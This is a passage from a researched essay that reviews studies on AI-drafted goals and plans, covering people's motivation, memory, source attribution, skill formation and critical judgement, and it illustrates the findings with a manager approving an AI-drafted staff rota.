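The chatbot trial ended as soon as people had set their goals, so it couldn't show whether they went on to pursue them. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) tested this in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults in Britain and America to one of three ways of setting career goals. One group just typed in three goals. Another first answered written questions about their background, what energised them and what mattered most to them. The third discussed the same subjects with "Leon",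 an AI career coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model, and worked out their goals with it. These conversations lasted about 22 minutes on average.

Two weeks later, participants rated their progress from 1 to 7. The analysis covered the 323 who completed both sessions and passed the attention checks.

| How people set their goals | Average progress after two weeks |
|---|---|
| Typed them in without help | 3.02 |
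| Answered a written questionnaire first | 3.34 |
| Talked to the AI coach | 3.45 |

The AI coach did better than no help (*d* = 0.33), but it didn't significantly outperform the questionnaire (*d* = 0.08). Much of its benefit may therefore have come from making people think about their work before they set goals, which the questionnaire also did. But the comparison may make the questionnaire look more effective than it was, because the people who stayed in that group may have been unusually persistent. The software made the questionnaire group spend at least 20 minutes on the first session, and 53 of the 84 people who gave up during that session were from that group.

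Leon made people feel more accountable, in the sense of expecting to have to answer for their progress, than the questionnaire (*d* = 0.43) or no help (*d* = 0.68). The paper's title presents this as the reason the AI worked, and the evidence partly supports it. In the comparison with the questionnaire, Schimpf and colleagues estimated that accountability added 0.15 points of progress, but the total difference in progress between the two groups was too small to distinguish from zero. In the comparison with no help, Leon had a clear benefit, but the effect through accountability wasn't significant.

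The AI coach didn't increase commitment either, and people's goals fitted their interests and values about equally well in all three groups. People seem to have made more progress without feeling more committed to their goals. Someone who expects a check-in may do the work just to avoid an awkward conversation. This matters at work, where other people usually notice whether anyone follows a plan. The manager of the support desk may feel little attachment to an AI-drafted rota but enforce it anyway because her director will ask about waiting times.

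Leon's users made more progress than people who set goals alone, while the people who copied out GPT-5.2's goals did less than people who wrote their own. The two trials measured different outcomes, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the difference in method may help explain the results. Leon was instructed to follow users' own priorities, and it did so to the extent that 40% of its users' goals had nothing to do with their careers, compared with 13% among people who had no help. An AI can evidently play a large part in setting a goal without making people less likely to pursue it, at least if they still decide what the goal is.

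### When an algorithm chooses among people's own goals

An experiment from before the spread of chatbots also suggests that choosing the goal matters. For *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*, Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a web app that recommended which of a user's own goals to tackle first. Users entered at least five goals, broke them into milestones, and estimated how valuable each goal was and how long it would take. A planning algorithm then recommended the goal whose next milestone offered the most value per hour.

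The experiment had 259 participants. Some got the algorithm's recommendation, and others used a version of the app that picked one of their goals at random. A third group listed goals without the app and chose the most important one. The median motivation to pursue the chosen goal was 6.3 out of 10 with the algorithm, 6 with the random pick and 8 when people chose for themselves.

Users of the app had written every goal it could recommend, but they were still less motivated than people who had made their own choice. The algorithm's choices motivated users no better than random ones, so its reasoning doesn't seem to have helped or hurt motivation. In both versions of the app, the software made the choice. If the same holds for language models, people who write every word of a goal may still lose some motivation when an AI decides that it should come first.

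The comparison is imperfect because people who used the app spent about twice as long on the study and set goals for the next month, while those without it listed goals for the next week. Users of the algorithm planned to spend a median of two hours on their goal, compared with eight for people who chose their own, but this is a poor measure of commitment because the algorithm favoured goals that were quick to finish.

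Participants also rated the algorithm's picks as less useful and less interesting than the random ones. Lieder and colleagues point out that people's fondness for their own choices can't explain this, since participants had made neither choice. The researchers suspect that users understated how much more valuable their biggest goals were, which led the algorithm to recommend small, easy tasks. Current language models can take far more into account, so this failure is weak evidence of how well they would choose. But it shows that a system can optimise exactly what its designers specified and still recommend something people don't want.

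### What the words "AI-made" do

Participants in Chi and colleagues' trial also knew that an AI had written their goals, and that knowledge alone might have put them off. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, measured the effect of labelling text as AI-written in representative surveys of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. They asked people to help choose a slogan for a campaign to encourage drinking more water. Everyone rated the same three slogans, but half read that a marketing professional had written them and half read that AI marketing software had.

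People who saw the AI label rated the slogans as less creative and less persuasive. They also found judging them slightly less meaningful, by about 0.07 standard deviations. At the end, the researchers invited everyone to suggest a slogan of their own. About 26% did overall, but the AI label reduced the share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13% of the average. The label clearly lowered the share in the Netherlands and had no detectable effect in the United States, although the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

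The label could therefore account for some of what Chi and colleagues found, though probably not most of it. It made people less willing to contribute even though the work was identical, but its effect on meaning was 0.07 standard deviations, much smaller than the drop of more than one standard deviation in ownership and commitment. The comparison is rough, since people may care much more about who wrote their goals for the year than about who wrote a slogan about water. In Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, the researchers who studied the label also caution that participants judged a short piece of work and never used an AI system themselves.

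Other studies have found mixed evidence on whether labels matter. Nikolova and colleagues describe an experiment by Abel and Johnson in which people read a short story and then did a typing task. Those who believed ChatGPT had written the story typed about 19% more words than those who believed a person had. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments were about as persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or left unlabeled.

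Labels may matter more when a message asks people to act. According to PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, participants found health advice more credible, and were more willing to follow it, when they believed it came from a human nurse. The University of Michigan's *A pocket-sized personal trainer* describes a study of 630 adults aged 40 and over, whose response to AI-written messages encouraging exercise depended partly on whether they knew an AI had written them. Neither study followed people long enough to see whether they acted on a plan.

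The effect of AI involvement may also depend on how committed people already are. For *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (2026), Abel, Dawi and colleagues recruited 1,491 volunteers to write fundraising messages for a charity that fights hunger. Among volunteers who weren't very committed to the cause, those whose messages an AI would evaluate put in 11% to 14% less effort than those with a human evaluator. Among strongly committed volunteers, the type of evaluator made no difference. The AI judged the work rather than drafting it, so the result applies only loosely to goals. Still, it suggests that an AI's help in writing a goal may give half-hearted people a reason to drop it but may not matter to people who are already committed.

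### Separating the AI, the label and the imposition

Researchers could repeat Chi and colleagues' trial with three more groups to separate the effects of having an AI write the goals, being told that it did, and having no choice of goals. One group would receive goals from a human coach who had read the same reflection. Another would receive AI-written goals but believe that a coach had written them. The third would know that an AI had written the goals but could replace any of them with others from a longer list.

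| Comparison | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| Compulsory goals from a coach, against goals that people wrote themselves | Having someone else set the goals |
| Compulsory goals from a coach, against AI-written goals that people believe came from a coach | What the AI writes |
| AI-written goals that people believe came from a coach, against the same kind of goals with an honest label | The AI label |
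| AI-written goals that people can refuse, against AI-written goals that they must accept | The lack of choice |

If researchers could add only one group, the most useful would be one given compulsory goals by a coach. If people felt as little ownership of these as of the AI's goals, AI authorship would make no special difference, and the older research on assigned goals would apply almost directly. If they felt much more ownership of the coach's goals, researchers would need the other groups to find out whether the label or the text caused the difference. Labels have had small effects, and motivation dropped when an app chose among people's own goals. These findings suggest that imposing a goal will matter more than using an AI to write it, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

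Telling people that a coach wrote an AI's goals deceives them. An honest alternative is for a coach to read the AI's goals, adopt them and present them in person. Nakai and Hirose used a similar design in *An Experimental Study on the Introduction of AI for Feedback*, in which 400 people read about a fictional case of feedback on work goals. They varied separately whether an AI or a supervisor had written the feedback and which of them presented it. Participants thought the feedback was more responsible when a supervisor presented it, but it made no difference who had written it. Neither the writer nor the presenter affected how fair or satisfying they found it. A manager who presents an AI-drafted target to her team in her own name may therefore lose little by not having written it, though the study didn't measure whether anyone would work towards the target.

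A trial with all five groups would have to start with about 1,250 people to end up with the 176 per group that Chi and colleagues needed, assuming 29% don't return after two weeks. It would also need a measure of action that doesn't rely on participants' word, such as a step count, a course enrolment or a transfer into a savings account.

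## What people remember and understand of plans they did not write

In Chi and colleagues' study, participants with AI-written goals remembered less about them two weeks after setting them than participants who had written their own. Forgetting a personal goal is harmful because people can't work towards something they don't recall. Forgetting the text of a long plan may matter much less. A manager who approved an AI-drafted rota can open the file to see who is working on Thursday. But the file doesn't include the reason for limiting leave in January, or a reminder that the temps need training.

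Someone who approves an AI's plan could know what it says without knowing the reasons for it, and could know both without seeing where it will fail. Psychologists have studied for decades how people remember what a text says, but they have much less evidence about whether people who approve an AI's plan know its reasons and can find its weak points.

### The generation effect

People remember information better when they produce it than when they read it. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, named this finding and devised the standard test for it. They wanted to test the common belief that people learn by doing. A fair test was difficult because people who make up their own words may choose ones they would have remembered anyway.

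They solved this by making the answers predictable. A student at the University of Toronto might get a card with the word "rapid" and the letter "f", be told that the missing word was a synonym, and say "fast". Another student got a card with both words printed on it. Both students said both words aloud, so they spoke the same words equally often. Later, they had to pick out these words from among new ones.

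Slamecka and Graf ran five experiments with 12 or 24 students each. In all of them, students remembered words they had produced better than words they had read. In the last experiment, students saw one word of a rhyming pair, such as "save", and tried to recall its partner, "cave". Over five rounds, they recalled 68% of the words they had produced and 61% of those they had read. In an earlier recognition test, the benefit applied only to the words students produced, not to the printed words that prompted them. If plans work the same way, a manager who rewrites one line of an AI's draft will remember that line better, but not the lines around it.

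Hundreds of experiments have since repeated the comparison. In 2007, Bertsch and colleagues combined 86 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.40. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy et al., 2020) analysed 310 experiments from 126 articles. On average, people remembered 47.8% of what they had read and 58.1% of what they had produced. Small experiments tended to find larger effects, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. McCurdy and colleagues estimated that a study of unlimited size would find a difference of 8 percentage points.

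The average hides a lot of variation.

| Type of experiment | Remembered after reading | Remembered after producing | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people read some items and produced others | 45.6% | 60.0% | 14.4 |
| Different people read and produced | 50.0% | 57.3% | 7.3 |
| Test straight afterwards | 47.9% | 57.9% | 10.0 |
| Test after more than a day | 44.4% | 60.8% | 16.4 |
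| Made-up words with no meaning | 43.9% | 44.3% | 0.4 |
| Memory for visual details such as the colour of the print | 59.4% | 54.1% | −5.3 |

The 7-point difference between separate groups is probably the best guide for someone who either writes or receives a whole plan. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) warned that the effect looks larger than it is when the same people do both tasks, partly because they pay more attention to the items they produce. This uneven attention is a flaw in an experiment, but it could also occur at work. A manager who writes half of a rota and leaves the rest to an AI may concentrate on her own half and remember the AI's half especially badly.

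The larger effect after a day or more also matters, because people usually need to remember a plan for weeks. However, few of the experiments tested memory after such a long delay.

In *Generation effect*, a page of research notes, Matuschak quotes a passage explaining that people who produce every item on a list often recall no more of it than people who read it, and sometimes less, because the effort spent on each item disrupts their memory for the order. Order matters in plans too, but a plan usually has reasons for its order that a list of words lacks, so the manager doesn't have to memorise that training comes before answering calls.

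In these experiments, people who only read the items remembered slightly more when they expected a test (48.9%) than when they didn't (45.8%). People who produced the items remembered about 58% either way. Telling a manager that her director will question her about the rota might therefore help her remember it slightly better.

### Why producing something helps memory

The effort of producing something doesn't seem to explain why people remember it better. If it did, harder tasks should help more, but McCurdy and colleagues found that easy tasks improved memory by 17.7 points over reading and difficult ones by 17.1. The experiments defined difficulty in different ways, so this doesn't entirely rule out effort. But it gives designers little reason to think that people will remember a plan better just because approving it is tedious. Chi and colleagues made people retype the AI's goals word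 for word, and despite that effort, people still remembered them less well.

Hirshman and Bjork proposed that producing a word helps people remember it because they focus on what is distinctive about it and link it to the prompt that led them to it. McCurdy and colleagues found good support for this explanation. Producing words helped in recognition tests, where people have to tell a word from similar ones. It also helped when people saw the prompt and had to recall the word that went with it, which depends on the link between the two. The benefit was smaller, though still clear, when people had to recall a list without prompts.

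The links seem likely to carry over to plans, because a plan consists largely of links. The manager who writes her own rota limits leave and adds temps in the first fortnight, both because of the returns, so remembering one decision helps her recall the other. In an AI's draft, the two decisions might appear on different pages with nothing to connect them. Attention to distinctive details should carry over too, but may be less useful, since she can look them up.

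Having more freedom in what they write also seems to help people remember it. People remembered 64% of what they produced when the instructions were loosest, compared with 53% when they got a prompt, a rule and part of the answer. Writing a plan from scratch allows far more freedom than completing "rapid–f", so experiments with word lists may underestimate the benefit of writing one's own plan. But someone who can write whatever she likes may write what she already knew and would remember anyway.

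The generation effect, in which people remember what they produce better than what they read, also depends on the material making sense to them. Gardiner and Hampton (1985) found the effect for familiar compounds such as "cheesecake" but not for unfamiliar ones such as "cheese ketchup", and concluded that the item must form a single unit in the mind. A manager who fills a template with consultants' jargon she doesn't understand may remember it no better than if she had read it.

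Slamecka and Graf also considered the possibility that producing a word is itself an act of recall. The student who says "fast" retrieves it from what she already knows, and retrieving something once can make it easier to retrieve again. They weren't sure this explained their results, because earlier studies had conflicting results on whether recalling something helps people recognise it later. The idea matters for plans because recalling one fact can bring related ones to mind, as scheduling the temps might remind the manager of their training. Experiments with word lists can't show whether this happens, because they test memory only for the word itself, not for whatever else the student thought of.

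### Forgetting whose idea it was

Source memory is memory of where an idea or text came from. Students in Slamecka and Graf's research had fairly good source memory, correctly saying whether they had produced or read a word 74% of the time. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested whether people remember which ideas came from an AI system.

In one experiment, 184 people in the United States and Britain suggested solutions to eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. They gave five ideas for each problem, each in a few keywords, and later wrote a sentence explaining every idea. They did half of each task on their own and half with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. When they used the chatbot, they had to paste in its text instead of typing their own. Everyone therefore ended up with four kinds of solution, depending on whether the idea, the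 sentence, both or neither came from the AI.

About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than one in ten had guessed there would be a memory test.

| Who had the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
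|---|---|---|---|
| The person | The person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| The AI | The person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| The person | The AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| The AI | The AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues report these differences as changes in odds, which can sound more dramatic than percentages. Being right 91.5% of the time means odds of nearly 11 to 1, and being right 79% of the time means odds of a little under 4 to 1. Mixing human and AI work therefore cut the odds of being right about the sentence by about two thirds, although people were still right about four times in five. It cut the odds of being right about the idea much more, by 86% when the AI wrote the sentence and by 95% when the AI had the idea.

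When people had put an AI's idea into their own words, they credited themselves with the idea about six times in ten, which is worse than chance. The sentence probably misled them. The researchers showed people only the sentences, so they had to work out or remember which idea lay behind each one. Their answers depended about as much on who had written the sentence as on who had had the idea. They claimed 92% of their own ideas when they had also written the sentence, but only 64% when the AI had written it. A test that showed the original keywords might have produced fewer mistakes.

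People were also hardly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100 for ideas in mixed work. At the end, they overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

Zindulka and colleagues explain the errors with source monitoring theory. It holds that people infer where an idea came from by how the memory feels, because the memory doesn't include a record of its source. A memory of working something out suggests that the idea was their own, while a memory of a voice or a page suggests that they heard or read it. A chatbot's suggestion leaves few such clues because it appears on the same screen as the user's own work and in similar language. If users then think and write about the suggestion, they will remember doing so and may take that as evidence that the idea was theirs.

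This is how the manager might come to defend an AI's idea as her own. Suppose she explains the limit on leave to her staff at three meetings, in her own words, and finds better arguments for it each time. By the end of January, she may remember the arguments clearly but hardly remember the draft. When someone asks why the desk limited leave, she will say she decided to, and give reasons she thought of only after approving the plan. She wouldn't be lying, but her account would mislead anyone trying to find out how the decision was made.

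No participant in the experiment had to defend an idea, so researchers still need to test whether people who mistake an AI's idea for their own argue harder for it. People also often made the opposite mistake, crediting the AI with their own idea 36% of the time when it had written the sentence. A manager could sincerely blame the software for a bad decision that was hers.

The experiment is also a reason to be wary when people say they remember a plan. Participants claimed to have worked on 39% of the new sentences about problems they had seen, even though each contained an invented name, such as one for a genetically modified kelp. The manager might similarly "remember" that her rota allowed for training, just because a sensible rota would.

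### Essays people couldn't quote

For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 54 people write essays over three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. ChatGPT users also reported the least ownership of their essays, and people who worked without tools reported the most.

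The study attracted a lot of attention, mostly for its brain recordings, and some coverage treated it as proof that chatbots damage the brain. In a published comment, Stanković and colleagues argued for more cautious conclusions. They objected to the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in the reported results, and missing detail that would make the work hard to reproduce. Zindulka and colleagues also note the small sample. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which ChatGPT users had to write without it and people who had worked without tools could use it.

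These criticisms weaken the claims about the brain more than the result about quoting, since a difference of 15 to 2 is very unlikely to be chance even in groups of 18. But being unable to quote an essay doesn't show that its author couldn't explain the argument. People who paste in a sentence haven't had to compose it, so it would be surprising if they could recite it. The researchers also hadn't warned anyone in the first session that they would have to quote, and ChatGPT users did considerably better in later sessions.

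The study also does not show that forgetting an essay made people feel less ownership of it, since using ChatGPT could have caused both the forgetting and the weaker sense of ownership. *The AI Memory Gap* suggests that forgetting can even strengthen people's sense of ownership over time, because people who forget where an idea came from often conclude that it was theirs.

### Learning a code library with and without AI

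Testing whether people understand something requires a different test from asking them to quote it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether software developers understood a tool they had just used. They recruited 52 developers, most of them junior, who regularly programmed in Python but didn't know Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Each developer had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution on request. All the developers then took a quiz without AI. They had known about the quiz in advance, but the researchers had encouraged them to code as fast as they could.

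According to Anthropic, which supported the research, developers with the assistant averaged 50% and those without it averaged 67% (*d* = 0.74). Those with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding what is wrong with code and why. This is worrying because people who supervise AI-written code need to be able to debug it.

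Shen and Tamkin suggest that developers without AI learned debugging by making mistakes. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports that these developers ran into three times as many errors as those with AI. Some of the errors involved Trio features that the quiz covered. People who delegated the code to the assistant avoided these errors but missed the chance to learn how Trio fails.

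The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the developers who had AI by how they used it.

| How developers used the AI | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to check code and fix bugs | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
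| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 developers who used the AI to understand what they were doing averaged about 69%, slightly more than developers without AI. This suggests that people can get help from an AI and still learn. The two people with the highest average let the AI write their code and differed from the delegators mainly in asking about it afterwards, but two people are far too few to rely on. The seven who asked about concepts are somewhat better evidence, and they had to fix many errors themselves.

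Developers also chose how to use the AI, so the table can't show that asking questions raised their scores. Curious or capable developers may ask more questions and would probably do well on a quiz anyway. To find out whether the questions help, researchers would have to assign people at random to ask them.

The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, points out that about half of the developers with AI spent most of their time retyping its code instead of pasting it. The retypers scored as poorly as those who pasted. This fits the research on word lists, where the benefit comes from working out the answer, not from writing it down. The retyping also explains why AI saved so little time. Goedecke calculates that developers with AI were 25% faster when the retypers are excluded.

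Goedecke accepts that people learn less when an AI does the work, but argues that they may make up for it by completing more tasks. An engineer who makes twice as many changes will see more of the software, though in less depth. Employers also pay engineers to deliver software, not to learn about it. These are fair points about a career, but they don't help someone judge a particular change.

He also questions the use of GPT-4o, which was already old when the trial took place. Current coding agents can do the whole task with far less help. A better assistant might give clearer explanations to developers who ask for them, but it would leave delegators with fewer errors to learn from. The trial may therefore underestimate how much learning delegators miss. The trial also ended with the quiz, so it can't show whether the developers without AI still knew more about Trio a month later.

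### Knowing a plan's reasons and weak points

These studies, which used word lists, personal goals and essays, give good evidence that people remember less of what an AI writes for them, at least when they do little with it. For many plans, forgetting is the easiest problem to solve, because people can reread the plan.

Rereading won't help the manager if the plan never included the reasons. None of the studies asked people who had approved a plan why it contained a particular step. *The AI Memory Gap* measured whether people knew where an idea came from, not whether they knew why it was a good idea. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested understanding of a code library, not of the choices the AI had made. Felder and colleagues came closer with their closed-plan questions to users of coding agents.

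Other research on programmers suggests that people do lose track of reasons. In a survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that when they used AI they had less control over the design of their code and more often lost track of what it was supposed to do, though they found and fixed bugs about as much as before. These are self-reports, and developers who have stopped following their code may misjudge how well they understand it. *ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment in which students had to change unfamiliar software. The AI seemed to help students with a moderate grasp of the system complete changes that others couldn't, but even those who used it struggled to form an accurate picture of how the parts fitted together. A working result is therefore poor evidence that the person who submitted it understands it.

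Researchers have done the least to measure whether people can see where a plan will fail. The closest evidence is the debugging part of the Trio quiz, but there the developer is looking at code that contains the fault. The support-desk manager has to notice what her plan leaves out, so she could answer every question about the rota correctly and still put untrained temps on the phones.

She might have noticed the problem if she had written the rota herself. The generation effect makes this plausible, but people also overlook things in plans they write themselves, and the experiments compared memory for the same correct answers, not how many omissions people caught. To test this directly, researchers could teach managers a constraint, have half of them write a rota and half approve one that ignores the constraint, and then count how many in each group noticed the problem before the rota took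 effect.

Repeated delegation could also make failures harder to spot, because people may know less about the work when they check a plan. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people could ask AI for help in the middle phase but not in the last. Those who had asked did worse once the help was gone, although people who were already struggling may have been more likely to ask. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such experiments are small, while AI companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what anyone can do without the AI. A manager who has scheduled staff by hand for ten years can draw on that experience when she reads an AI's rota, but researchers don't yet know how well someone who had never had to write a rota would check one.

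## Why authors are poor critics of their own plans

People tend to judge their own ideas leniently. If the support desk manager had written the January rota herself and forgotten the training week, she might have been less likely to spot the mistake later. This leniency is the strongest reason to think AI drafting could improve scrutiny, because someone who didn't write a plan can read it critically from the start.

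### Rejecting one's own arguments

It is hard to show that people judge their own arguments by different standards from other people's, because the arguments also differ in quality. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, used a trick to avoid this problem. They recruited 237 people in the United States online and gave them five logic problems. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and explained their choice. Immediately afterwards, they saw each problem again with a reminder of their own answer, alongside a different answer and explanation supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds.

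On the fourth problem, the reminder showed an answer the participant hadn't given, and the researchers presented the participant's real answer and explanation as another participant's. When the researchers later revealed the swap, 47% of participants said they hadn't noticed it. Of these, 56% had rejected their own argument and kept the answer that wasn't theirs.

A second experiment, with 174 people, added an earlier step. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote a justification for it and could change the answer while writing. The table covers only people who did not notice the trick.

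| What people were judging | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Their own answer, while justifying it (second experiment) | 24% | 20% |
| Their own argument, presented as someone else's (first experiment) | 41% | 66% |
| Their own argument, presented as someone else's (second experiment) | 43% | 69% |

Writing a justification didn't help people tell their good answers from their bad ones. When they thought their own arguments came from a stranger, they became harsher and more discerning. Practice probably doesn't explain the change, because they had already revisited the problems while justifying their answers.

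In the first experiment, the share of right answers among these people rose from 41% to 62%, but the trick itself produced some of that gain. The researchers attributed the right answer to people who had answered wrongly, so those people only had to keep it to end up right. If people had rejected good and bad arguments equally often, about 51% would still have ended up right. They rejected 66% of the bad arguments and 41% of the good ones, and that difference is better evidence that they were thinking critically.

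Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that the analysis excluded the participants who noticed the trick, about half of the total. They tended to have done well on the problems. A sceptic could therefore say that the remaining participants hadn't paid much attention to the problems or to their own answers. The experiments may show how careless reasoners improve when they judge a stranger's work, and provide less evidence about careful ones.

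The result also depends on disagreement, because participants believed they had given a different answer and so had a reason to look for faults in the one in front of them. Trouche and colleagues cite older research in which people who agreed with a conclusion accepted more of the arguments for it and were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, even when someone else had written them. The manager has no competing rota in mind and wants a plan that works. The AI's plan looks as if it will, so she may check it no more carefully than she would her own.

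Labelling a plan as AI-written may not be enough to change this. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a test in which people read equally strong arguments from sources they either trusted or distrusted, and the source didn't seem to affect how they judged the arguments. Mercier and Sperber expect a speaker's standing to influence how hard people try to understand the reasons, but not how they judge them after making that effort. If that is right, the label on the manager's rota will mainly affect how closely she reads it.

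### Optimistic planners and pessimistic observers

Research on the planning fallacy is closer to the manager's situation than logic problems are. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave this name to people's confidence that their own project will go to plan even though they know most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo when they would hand in their final-year theses. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5, excluding four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it could. *Backward planning*, a later paper, lists studies that found the same bias in many kinds of personal, academic and work tasks.

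The students knew about their past delays but didn't take them into account. In another experiment, students described how late they had finished earlier assignments and then predicted when they would finish a new one, but they were still too optimistic. The bias disappeared only when the researchers made them connect their past experience to the new assignment.

Buehler and colleagues then asked 123 other students to predict when another student would finish a computer assignment. These observers saw that student's deadline and prediction, along with the student's thoughts about the task, a record of past completion times, or both.

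| | Students doing the assignment | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 5.5 days | 8.5 days |
| Average time actually taken | 6.8 days | 6.8 days |
| Average size of error, in either direction | 1.8 days | 2.7 days |
| Mentioned the student's past record | 2.4% | 48% |

Observers were much more willing to consider what had gone wrong before, and about four times as likely to mention possible problems. But they were too pessimistic, and their predictions were at least as far from the truth as the students' own, although the difference in error wasn't statistically significant. In Trouche and colleagues' experiments, distance from an argument improved people's judgement, whereas here it mostly made them more pessimistic. A more pessimistic reader of the manager's rota might add a training week, but might also hire two temps the desk doesn't need.

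Buehler and colleagues suggest that observers thought about obstacles partly because their job was to decide whether a prediction was credible, while the students were working out how to finish the assignment. A manager who receives a draft rota could approach it either way. If she reads it thinking about how to put it into practice, she may think like a planner even though she didn't write the plan.

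A reviewer's predictions may also depend on what she reads. Observers who saw only the other student's thoughts and plans predicted a completion time of 8.0 days, slightly less than the 8.8 days predicted by those who saw only past completion times. The difference was small and statistically borderline, but it is worrying for AI drafts, which usually describe how things will go and may contain nothing about how similar work went in the past.

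### Which changes owners accept

*Blind in one eye* (Baer and Brown, 2012) reports two experiments in which people who felt an idea was their own eagerly took up suggestions that expanded it but shunned suggestions that cut something out. *Let it go!* (2012), an account of the research from Baer's university, Washington University in St. Louis, describes the second reaction as territorial.

An owner who accepts a lot of advice can therefore look open-minded while her plan keeps its worst parts. If the manager had written the rota, she might welcome a colleague's idea for a second fallback but resist the suggestion that three temps are too many. Her response to advice about the missing training might depend on how it was worded. "Add a training week" expands the plan, while "take the temps off the phones until the 8th" removes something from it, although the two changes have much the same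 effect. Baer and Brown studied how people respond to other people's suggestions, so their results don't directly show which flaws owners find for themselves. But an owner who resists a colleague's cuts seems unlikely to be keen to look for cuts on her own.

Ownership can also discourage other people from criticising. *Help me out* (Fradera, 2015) reports a later experiment in which Brown and Baer asked 230 students in Singapore for feedback on a proposal to promote a restaurant. In one version, the covering letter claimed the idea with a "hands off" message, which made reviewers less enthusiastic about improving it. An AI-drafted rota has no author whose feelings colleagues need to spare, which is an advantage if the manager circulates it as a draft, but she may lose that advantage if she presents it as her own.

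### Staying with a failing plan

Scrutiny also matters after approval, when results start to come in. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of an earlier decision. In the best-known experiment, which Barry Staw published in 1976, 240 University of Illinois students played a financial officer at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while others read that a different officer had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, good or bad for the chosen division, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students gave more to the chosen division when they had chosen it themselves (*d* = 0.49), and they gave the most when it had also done badly.

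Later attempts to repeat this have had mixed success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, writing in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), gave Staw's scenario to 365 Polish speakers and found no effect of personal responsibility. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing better. The Polish version left out a step in the original experiment that asked people to justify their first choice in writing. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this failure and one mixed result from 2022.

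*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) reports partial support in a sample of 400 people. The table shows how much of the $20 million participants gave to the division that had received the first investment.

| | Chose the division themselves | Another officer chose it |
|---|---|---|
| The division had done well | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
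| The division had done badly | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

People gave more money to the division they had chosen, but the gap was larger after success than after failure, the opposite of what Staw found. Even people whose chosen division had failed gave most of the money to the other one, so they don't seem to have clung to a failed choice. Some people may also have had reasons to prefer their chosen division from the start, which would raise their second investment even if they felt no need to save face. There is therefore fairly good evidence that authors favour their own decisions, but only weak evidence that failure makes them more committed.

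*The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment* (Lee, Keil and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that fits AI-drafted plans better, because it separated setting a goal from working towards it. Students had a minute to circle as many of the letter "a" in a passage as they could. Some set their own target, some received a target that another student had set, and some skipped the first round and took over from a student who had missed the target. They then divided two more minutes between the missed target and a new task. Those who set the target gave it 71% of the time, those who received it and worked on it 60%, and those who inherited it 51%. Only the difference between 71% and 51% was statistically significant.

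On the day she signs, the manager is most like someone who has inherited a goal. By the third week of January, she is more like someone who received a goal and then worked on it, and she may find it harder to give up. But the experiment can't show that continuing would be a mistake. The letters students had already circled still counted, so keeping the old target could be sensible. And 51% is close to an even split, which may mean that the inheritors didn't much care, rather than that they had judged the target well.

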